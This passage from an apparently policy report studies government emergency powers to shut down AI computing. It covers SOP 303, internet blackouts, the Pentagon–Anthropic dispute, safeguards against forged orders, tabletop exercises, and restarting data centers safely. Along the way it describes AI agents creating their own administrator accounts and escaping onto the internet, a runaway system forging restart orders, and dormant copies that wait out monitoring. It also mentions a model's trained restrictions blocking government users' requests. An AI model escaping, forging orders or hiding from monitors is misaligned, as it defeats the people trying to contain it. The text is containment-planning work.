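NSTAC recommended a single process for such decisions, and in March 2006 federal officials approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). Under SOP 303, either a state's homeland security adviser (or someone the adviser designates) or the operations center of the Department of Homeland Security decides to cut service, anywhere from a single tunnel to a whole metropolitan area. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, an office that works with the phone companies. The National Coordinating Center checks that the request is genuine and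 asks a fixed series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the companies that serve the area. Once the danger has passed, it uses a similar process to restore service.

Cloud providers could use a similar arrangement for AI. Each provider would deal with one office it already knew, instead of judging urgent calls from officials in fifty states. The procedure also covers restoring service, which most AI proposals neglect. But nobody outside the executive branch has to agree to a shutdown. Bankston (2012), then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that courts have no role before or after a shutdown, and called the procedure "flatly unconstitutional". The phone companies supported the procedure, presumably because it protects them from conflicting orders.

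### Should the procedure be secret?

In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked Homeland Security for the text of SOP 303 and the series of questions. According to EPIC, the department said it couldn't find any such records. After EPIC appealed, the department found the document but released little more than one sentence and some headings.

A district judge ordered the department to release the document in 2013. The government appealed, arguing that impostors could learn how the center verifies requests, pose as officials and interfere with a shutdown or restoration. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015) and allowed the department to keep most of the document secret. The department later released a slightly fuller version, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the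 case in January 2016.

The government had a good reason to hide phone numbers and passwords, but the verification is too weak if reading the procedure is enough to impersonate an official. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and keep only the keys secret. An AI plan could likewise publish who may order a stop, on what grounds and for how long. This would also help a company recognize an order that doesn't follow the procedure.

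SOP 303 also doesn't restrain someone who already controls the equipment. In July 2011, a police officer for BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, shot and killed Charles Hill, and protests followed. In August, ahead of another protest, BART officials cut cell service in four stations for three hours. BART ran the underground equipment itself, so it didn't need to ask the National Coordinating Center or the phone companies. People on those platforms couldn't call for help by cell phone, whether or not they were protesting.

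California responded in 2013 with a law that generally requires a government body to get a court order before it cuts off communications to protect public safety. In an extreme emergency officials may act first, but they must then apply to a judge for an order, normally within six hours.

### Forged orders and honest mistakes

In 2021 hackers used stolen police email accounts to send Apple and Meta forged emergency requests for customer data, and both companies reportedly complied. The requests worked because companies are used to helping the police quickly when someone's life may be in danger. A forged order to stop a dangerous AI system would exploit the same habit.

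An attacker can also take control of the shutdown equipment directly, without faking an order. In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The equipment that Texas now requires for disconnecting large data centers would be an obvious target for a similar attack.

A runaway AI system could forge orders itself. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in July, so an order to restart a system could plausibly come from that system. Restart orders therefore need at least as much checking as stop orders. An agent might also try to get the defenders' computers shut down, which would be easier if providers checked only that an order sounded urgent.

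Genuine officials make mistakes too. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. An authorized person sent the warning through the proper channel, so better authentication would not have prevented it.

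On the day of the 2005 London bombings, a police force asked the phone company O2 to restrict service around Aldgate station to priority users. O2 verified that the request came from the police and complied for more than four hours, although the group coordinating the emergency response had already decided against such restrictions. The company could not confirm that the police were following the agreed plan. The incident is a good argument for sending every order through one office.

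### What internet shutdowns show about silencing opponents

On the night of January 27, 2011, with huge protests planned for the next day, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Nearly all of the country's networks lost their connection to the global internet within about half an hour and stayed offline for five days. The mobile operator Vodafone said that Egyptian law allowed the authorities to issue such an order and that it had to obey. President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February anyway. A court later fined Mubarak and two other officials about $90 million over the shutdown, but a higher court canceled the fines in 2018.

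*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the campaign group Access Now, recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 125 were connected with armed conflict and 64 with protests. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests.

Access Now opposes all internet shutdowns, and its total includes both blocks on a single app and nationwide blackouts, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost access or for how long. But the total probably misses some small, local shutdowns. In one of the most serious cases, Iran imposed one of its most complete blackouts in January 2026, during mass protests in which security forces killed thousands of people.

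A government could use control over computing in the same way, because newspapers, messaging apps and opposition parties also rent cloud servers. It might even find this easier than a blackout. Egypt's blackout was costly and obvious because it hurt banks and businesses as well as protesters. Account suspension is useful against a dangerous agent because it can target a single customer, but this also makes it useful for censorship. Suspending one account costs the government almost nothing, and people may assume that the website has a technical fault.

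### Anuradha Bhasin and what officials did next

India is the most useful test of legal safeguards because it has written rules and independent courts, yet had by far the most internet shutdowns of any country from 2019 to 2025 (Internet Society, *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025*, 2026). In August 2019, the Indian government cut phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, an editor at the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the blackout in the Supreme Court because it prevented the newspaper from publishing normally.

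The court ruled in January 2020, five months into the shutdown. It held that India's constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, and that officials can't suspend service indefinitely under the rules. A suspension must be necessary and proportionate. Officials must publish each order so people can challenge it, and a committee must review it regularly.

The court told officials to review their orders and withdraw any that failed these tests, but it didn't restore the connection itself. Slow mobile internet returned later that month, limited to approved websites, and fast mobile internet returned only in February 2021.

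Compliance elsewhere in India has been poor. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that neither of the two responsible national ministries kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation found in 2023 that 18 states had shut down the internet in the previous three years, and that 11 of them had not published their orders as the court required. Access Now counted more than 100 shutdowns in India in 2020 and again in 2023. The number fell to 65 in 2025, but the judgment came too long before then to be an obvious cause.

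The judgment still gave people grounds to sue, but a phone company had to obey an order whether or not officials had published it. An AI law could avoid this weakness by making publication a condition of an order's validity. If officials didn't post the order in a public register within 24 hours, with sensitive technical details removed, the cloud provider could stop obeying it, which would give officials a practical reason to publish.

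### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the most relevant recent dispute is about Pentagon pressure on Anthropic, whose Claude models it had used since 2024. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

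Hegseth met the company's leaders on February 24 and gave them until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what he threatened to do if they refused. The Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

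The government has a serious security argument. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. Commanders have a problem if they can't be sure a tool will work, even if its maker means no harm. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

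Two courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or technically enforce the two contractual limits. The judge also found it hard to reconcile a fear of sabotage with the threat to declare the company essential, or with the Pentagon's continued attempts to reach a deal.

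On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the security concern and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

The rulings differ partly because the laws do. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which doesn't require a hostile motive. But the courts also saw the facts differently. The California judge attributed one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. On process, the Washington majority was satisfied that Anthropic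 could respond soon after the decision, while the California judge saw no urgency that justified acting before hearing from the company.

The security argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. It is a much weaker reason for cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business. Government lawyers effectively abandoned that position when they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work that isn't for the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

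On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

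This gave people a reason to doubt the motive for the Commerce Department's June order, though none of it was an emergency shutdown. The government may have been sincere both times, but an emergency power works better if companies don't have to guess why the government is using it.

### Favoring an ally during a shortage

Officials who ration computing can help a friend without ordering anyone to shut down. In the earlier example of a country that loses 40% of its capacity, ordinary businesses need 350 units and share 150, so each gets 43% of its need. Suppose an official gives one well-connected company all 50 units it needs. The other businesses then need 300 units and share 100, so each gets 33%.

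Few of the other companies would notice the favoritism, since each would know only that it was short of capacity during a disaster. The favored company could gain customers every day that its competitors' services ran slowly. Publishing each large user's share of capacity would expose the favoritism but also reveal something about the users' businesses. Auditors could instead check the shares in private and publish only the exceptions to the allocation rule.

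### Seven safeguards compared

The delays below are rough estimates of the extra time before the machines stop. They assume that officials and providers have prepared in advance.

| Safeguard | Danger it mainly addresses | Added delay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorization | Mistakes, forged orders and lone rogue officials | About 10 minutes | Both people answer to the same boss |
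| Authenticated channels | Forged orders | Seconds for a digital signature; a few minutes for a call back | Someone steals the keys |
| Published criteria | Silencing opponents; favoritism | None | The wording is too vague |
| Automatic expiry | Long shutdowns for political reasons | None | Officials keep renewing the order |
| Rapid court review | Genuine orders without good grounds | None if it comes afterward; hours if it comes first | Judges defer to officials or take months |
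| Reports to the legislature | Silencing opponents; pressure on companies | None | Officials keep poor records, or their allies control the legislature |
| Compensation | Careless orders; pressure on companies | None | Money doesn't undo censorship |

Two-person authorization works best with more than two people on the list. Suppose each official answers an urgent call within ten minutes 80% of the time. If the plan names two officials and requires both, they will both answer in time only 64% of the time. If it requires any two of five, enough will answer 99.3% of the time. More officials holding authorization keys give an attacker more targets, but if each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker gets at least two of the five is only about 0.1%. These figures assume that the officials' responses are independent of one another, and that the thefts are too. One break-in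 at an agency could expose all five keys if they were held there, so the holders should work for different agencies.

**Authenticated channels** can be simple. The official fills in a standard order that lists the machines, the action, an expiry time and a unique number, then signs it with a secret key stored on a physical device. The provider's software checks the signature, and staff call the official back on a phone number they already have. The unique number and expiry time stop an attacker from resending an old order. Providers should also have a backup channel, since the emergency may take down the usual one.

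Published criteria need to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether an order meets them. A law that lets officials act against the risk that any person might "otherwise manipulate" a product leaves a lot of room for argument, as Anthropic found. A better rule would require the order to name the system, the harm it is causing or about to cause, and the evidence connecting the two. But criteria apply only to formal orders, and an official who merely threatens one may get the same result without satisfying them.

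With **automatic expiry**, a shutdown order lapses unless officials renew it. India has limited each internet suspension to 15 days since late 2020, but officials can issue another order when one runs out. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence and approval from a more senior official. In a containment emergency, expiry should end the legal duty to keep a system off, but it should not automatically turn the system back on.

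Court review was slow in the Anthropic case, even on an expedited schedule. The company filed its petition in Washington on March 9 and asked for an emergency pause two days later. The court refused on April 8, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final ruling came 200 days after the petition, when the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude had passed. That deadline was 180 days from March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

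California's law on phone shutdowns is a better model, because the government has to go to a judge within six hours of the shutdown. A similar rule for AI would need judges on call who can see classified evidence and consult an independent technical expert. Judges might still defer to the government, especially during a war. But officials will probably be more careful if they know they must explain themselves so soon.

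**Reports to the legislature** should cover orders as well as informal requests and threats, which the other safeguards miss. The reports should also go to opposition members. Britain's rejected amendment would have required a report within seven days, which is too late to affect most emergencies but soon enough to embarrass a minister who acted without good reason.

**Compensation** makes an unjustified order more expensive for the government and less damaging to the company. It works better if the money comes from the budget of the agency that gave the order. It is a weak safeguard against censorship, because a government may be willing to pay to shut down an opponent's website a week before an election.

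### Do safeguards make the power too slow?

Five of the seven safeguards add no delay if court review comes after the shutdown. The other two add perhaps 12 minutes in total, with two minutes for a call back and ten to reach a second official. Whether this delay is too long depends on how fast the harm is growing and how often orders are wrong.

Suppose a shutdown costs $200 million, the harm from a real incident grows by $10 million an hour, and the extra checks take 12 minutes and catch nine in ten mistaken or forged orders. The delay then costs at most $2 million, so the checks are worthwhile if more than about 1.1% of orders are wrong. That seems very likely, given how many alarms are false. But if the harm grows by $1 billion an hour, the delay costs up to $200 million, and the checks are worthwhile only if most orders are wrong.

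For such fast incidents, one official could order a small, temporary stop immediately, and the order would lapse unless a second official confirmed it within an hour. India's 2017 rules similarly let a less senior official suspend internet service if there was no time to reach the official who normally decides, but the order lapsed unless a superior confirmed it within 24 hours. The AI shutdown order should cover only a named account or cluster. Cutting off a whole region's network should always need more approvals, because a censor would want to do that.

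The checks would also be a small part of the total delay in many emergencies, as in July, when detection alone took eleven days. Perez describes a simpler failure at a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. A man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator, and for more than twenty minutes people walked past a marked stop button. The man later died. Nobody needed permission to stop the escalator, so removing approvals wouldn't have helped.

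A harder objection is that safeguards work only if the government obeys them. Requiring more signatures on Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown order would not have changed the result. Rulers who ignore the courts will also ignore expiry dates and reporting rules, and they will be able to use any shutdown equipment that an earlier, more careful government installed.

The risk of false orders and political misuse is a good reason not to build one central control panel for a country's data centers. If each company keeps its own switch, a government has to persuade many people to use them, and some may refuse an order that is plainly illegal. Separate switches also make it slower and harder to stop a dangerous system running at fifty providers. Regular drills could recover some of the lost speed without giving anyone sole power to switch off a country's computers.

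## Rehearsing the plan and restarting safely

If each company has its own off switch, stopping an AI system may depend on dozens of people who have never spoken to one another. They need a written plan and practice using it. They also need to know how to turn everything back on, which can take longer than the shutdown. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, engineers repaired the original fault in under three hours, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours.

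### What to write down beforehand

The plan should start with phone numbers. Each developer, cloud provider, data center operator and utility needs to list who will answer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and a backup. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on July 17, each company had part of the explanation for the break-in. A direct line between their security teams might have saved three days.

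The plan should also state what each person may do without approval. A duty engineer might be allowed to isolate one customer, a security chief to isolate a whole cluster, and two senior managers acting together to isolate a building. Without written limits, someone who could stop a cluster on Saturday night may wait until Monday to find out whether they are allowed to.

Contracts have to support those decisions. They need to give a cloud provider the right to isolate a customer without notice after a credible warning, and to state what the provider will pay the customer if the warning is wrong. They can also require the customer to keep someone on call and take part in a yearly drill.

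A list of dependent services is harder to get right, because companies don't always know what their systems rely on. During the October outage, some customers in every AWS region couldn't use Redshift, a data analysis service, for about an hour and a half. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a defect made Redshift look up these customers' accounts in Virginia, where the failure was. Engineers are more likely to find such dependencies by blocking one region in a test than by studying a diagram.

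The data center operator and the grid operator should agree on how fast the site's demand may fall in a shutdown and rise in a restart. At 10 MW a minute, for example, a 200 MW site would take 20 minutes to shut down and another 20 to restart.

Responders need a way to talk that doesn't run on the cloud they are shutting down. During an AWS outage in October, customers couldn't open or update a support case for almost three hours. The outage also disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, so a team with Signal as its backup could have lost its main and backup channels at once. A plan should name two channels that run on different companies' equipment, and everyone should have the phone list on paper.

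### What has happened to RAND's advice

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommended that developers set out clear escalation procedures, practice them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also wanted governments to agree on what loss of control means and how to recognize it. By November 2026, companies and governments had done some of this, though not necessarily because RAND suggested it.

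OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the clearest example of an escalation procedure. The company also holds exercises in which teams work through possible crises, according to a spokesperson cited in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment. Curi found that executives at several AI companies were planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. That may be useful to the companies, but it won't prepare anyone to shut down the hardware.

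California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports and protects employees who raise concerns, both of which RAND had suggested. Loss of control appears in the EU's code for general-purpose AI and in some developers' safety policies, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Britain's science department includes loss-of-control scenarios in its register of AI risks, according to a minister's answer to Parliament published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

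"Loss of control" still has no shared definition. Gruetzemacher uses one from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is narrower than RAND's because it requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The July incident arguably meets RAND's definition but not the narrower one. Two officials with the same facts could therefore disagree about whether to activate an emergency plan, so its triggers should not depend on the term.

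Containment has probably seen the least progress. Somani and colleagues warned that firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Developers have published much more about how they monitor models than about how well they can stop one that resists.

### What governments have rehearsed

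In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented crisis without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists took part at a Microsoft office in Virginia, including staff from OpenAI and Nvidia. CISA and the companies learned whom to contact at each other's organizations, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). An emergency plan can't work without those contacts.

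A second exercise that year tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure companies adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains what companies should report about an AI security incident and how CISA will share the information. Taking part is voluntary, and the playbook doesn't give anyone the power to stop a system.

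France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held an exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In the scenario, from ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), attackers corrupted an AI system's training data and later triggered a hidden backdoor, with an invented airport as the main target. Like CISA's exercises, this one treated AI mostly as something attackers might break into.

The first exercises about runaway AI took place that spring. On April 8, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran one in which participants played American agencies and foreign governments receiving ambiguous reports of a possible loss of control at an AI lab. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual," one participant said, according to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The participant also doubted that any single plan could cover every threat.

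RAND ran a harsher scenario four times, with players acting as the president's top security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that the attackers were AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

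The players' first response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If an AI system had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. A plan should list these steps first, because officials can take them while the investigation continues.

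In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a widespread shutdown. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but had only the government's general list of critical sectors. A sector such as energy or water is too broad to switch off, so a usable list would have to name buildings, owners and phone numbers.

These findings show what the players thought they lacked, which may differ from what they would lack in a real crisis. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation, so some of the confusion may have come from the format.

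*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France ran into similar problems. In each country, 15 to 20 of them played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional state-funded model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. Then a competitor released an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards, which took away most of the government's influence.

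The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They depended on the developer for information about the model's risks, and restricting the model meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would help settle whether there is a crisis, and perhaps make restrictions easier to defend politically, since a minister could point to a rule that predated the crisis. The officials also found that specific advice for the organizations most at risk was more useful than a general warning to the public.

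The US Army invited 14 technology executives, including some from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, to a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Army wanted to find AI tools it could adopt quickly. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, took away 19 points for reflection and improvement, but the Army's account doesn't list them.

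All of these exercises were discussions, and none of the published accounts describes anyone stopping or restarting a real machine. Some technology companies go further when preparing for ordinary breakdowns. Facebook, for example, has long run "storm" drills in which it takes a whole data center or region offline. Its engineers had never rehearsed a failure of the network linking its data centers, but when that happened in October 2021, the drills still helped them restore service gradually.

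### How the October 2025 outage outlasted its cause

Many services in AWS's Virginia region depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through a directory of network addresses, which AWS updates automatically. On the night of October 19, one copy of the updating software fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB, and the software couldn't repair it by itself.

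| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., October 19 | Programs can't find DynamoDB |
| 12:38 a.m., October 20 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the addresses, but the system that manages servers becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting the management system in parts |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual machines start to launch again, but a backlog soon delays their network connections |
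| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic check that has been removing healthy equipment |
| 10:36 a.m. | The network backlog is gone |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin lifting the limits |
| 1:50 p.m. | New virtual machines launch normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |
| 4:05 a.m., October 21 | The last affected Redshift clusters return |

The overload at 2:25 a.m. is the most useful part of the incident for anyone planning a restart. AWS's management system has to check in with every physical server every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unavailable, those checks failed, and the system gradually lost contact with its servers. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish contact with so many servers that the attempts expired before it could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, leading to what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

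For example, suppose 100,000 servers try to reconnect at once, the system handles 100 requests a second, and each request expires after five minutes. The first 30,000 succeed. The other 70,000 requests expire and those servers send new ones, but the system still has to work through the expired requests, which takes almost 12 minutes. By then the new requests have expired too, and the system makes no further progress. If engineers instead admit 20,000 servers at a time, each batch reconnects in 200 seconds, before its requests expire, and all 100,000 are back in about 17 minutes.

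The AWS engineers did something similar, but they had to work it out that night because they had no established recovery procedure for this failure. They had to do it again later in the recovery. New machines launched before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks wrongly marked equipment as failing and took it out of service.

Virtual machines that were running before the outage kept working. If a whole region were deliberately shut down, all its virtual machines would have to restart, so the overload could be much worse. AWS has since promised to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue and to test this kind of recovery regularly. It also switched off the faulty updating software worldwide and said it would fix the flaw before turning it back on.

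### Deciding that it is safe to restart

Starting a computer overwrites some of its data, so responders should copy the disks and logs first. They should keep one copy offline and record who has handled it. If they can spare the capacity, they should leave a few affected servers switched off for investigators, who may not yet know what they are looking for.

Responders then have to establish that the fault is gone. Gruetzemacher argues that they must eliminate the threat before relaxing containment, because otherwise the same conditions return. In an accidental incident, this may only require disabling whatever let the agents coordinate. A system working against its operators, however, might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade someone to release it. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by the day after testing resumed in July.

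A quiet period is weaker evidence than it seems that no copy has survived. Suppose responders think there is a 30% chance that a copy survives, and that a surviving copy would do something noticeable on one day in five. After ten quiet days, the chance falls to about 4%. But this estimate assumes that the copy behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and a capable copy could wait until the extra monitoring ended.

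It is safer to erase the machines, reinstall their software from copies made before the incident, and replace every password and key. Engineers should also reproduce the original escape on an isolated machine and show that the same method now fails. If they can't explain how the system got out, they aren't ready to restart it, but they could still use the cleaned machines for other work.

The person who approves a restart shouldn't be someone who loses money while the cluster is idle. A company could require approval from its security chief and from a reviewer outside the affected team. If officials ordered the stop, the same office should lift it, using criteria in the original order. Without such criteria, a company can be left waiting, as Anthropic was for 18 days in June. The British proposal NC12 would require regular drills, as well as a review before a data center reopens.

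These requirements are too strict for a capacity emergency. If a storm has cut the power and no AI system is under suspicion, hospitals need the computers back as soon as the equipment is safe.

### Power, cooling, networks, then jobs

Site staff restore power first, once the grid operator agrees. A site that has been running on generators also has to move back to the grid gradually. During Facebook's 2021 outage, power demand at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts, and engineers worried that restoring it suddenly would damage electrical systems.

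Cooling has to be running before the chips do any work. A rack drawing 130 kilowatts would heat 50 kilograms of water by about 30°C in 50 seconds if none of the heat escaped. Staff should check the pumps and flow, and look for leaks, on a few racks before starting the next batch.

The network should return in stages, starting with the separate network engineers use to control the machines, then login services and storage, then the fast links between chips, and finally the internet connection. If the login service runs on the cluster it protects, engineers can't sign in to restart the cluster because the login service is down too. This is another reason to keep emergency accounts on a separate system.

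Once automatic restarts are off, engineers can run harmless test jobs with the outside connection still closed. If nothing unexpected happens, they admit essential users in the order agreed beforehand, then everyone else in batches. The simplest warning of another collapse is that jobs are joining the queue faster than the system can clear them.

### A 24-hour drill

This invented drill starts at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A cloud provider runs a cluster of 100,000 chips that draws 200 MW, and one customer's AI agent is breaking into hospital computer systems. The times count from the first call. A real investigation would probably take days, so the organizers supply some of the findings.

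Shutting down the whole cluster for a day would cost $7.2 million at $3 per chip-hour. The provider could switch off 1,000 chips for $72,000 and simulate the rest, though this wouldn't test the effect on the grid or the overload at restart. Every message should begin with the word "exercise", because a drill in Hawaii in 2018 led to a false missile alert being sent to the public.

| Time | Event | Decision | Responsible party | Sign that the step has failed |
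|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A hospital traces an attack to the provider's network | Open an incident | Provider's duty manager | Nobody with authority answers within 15 minutes |
| 0:25 | Records point to one customer, who doesn't answer the phone | Isolate that customer's machines | Duty manager | Outgoing traffic continues |
| 1:00 | Staff find an administrator account that none of them created | Warn the grid operator, then isolate the whole cluster | Provider's security chief | Staff can do it only with the cluster's own tools |
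| 1:15 | The provider's chat system fails | Switch to the backup phone line | Incident coordinator | A team misses the roll call |
| 1:30 | A 911 center loses its dispatch software | Start a copy in another region | Provider and 911 center | Dispatchers can't log in, or their data is out of date |
| 2:00 | Responders finish copying logs and memory | Stop the suspect jobs at once and the rest over 20 minutes | Data center operator, with the grid operator | Jobs restart elsewhere, or demand falls too fast |
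| 5:00 | An unsigned message, supposedly from the government, orders a restart | Refuse, and call the official on a known number | Incident coordinator | Somebody starts preparing to restart |
| 8:00 | The day shift takes over | Confirm what is off and who may turn it on | Both shift leaders | Their lists differ |
| 12:00 | Investigators show how the agent got in and that the method no longer works | Approve or refuse a limited restart | Security chief and outside reviewer | They approve it without seeing the test results |
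| 14:00 | Power and cooling return to a tenth of the racks | Continue, or pause | Data center operator | Coolant overheats, or the grid operator can't reach anyone |
| 16:00 | During a test job, a rebuilt server tries to contact an unknown address | Keep the internet closed and rebuild that batch | Security chief | The server rejoins the cluster |
| 19:00 | The remaining servers pass their tests | Admit essential users, then others in batches | Provider's operations chief | The queue keeps growing |
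| 23:00 | The teams review the day | Assign each problem to a person, with a deadline | Outside reviewer | The same problem appears in the next drill |
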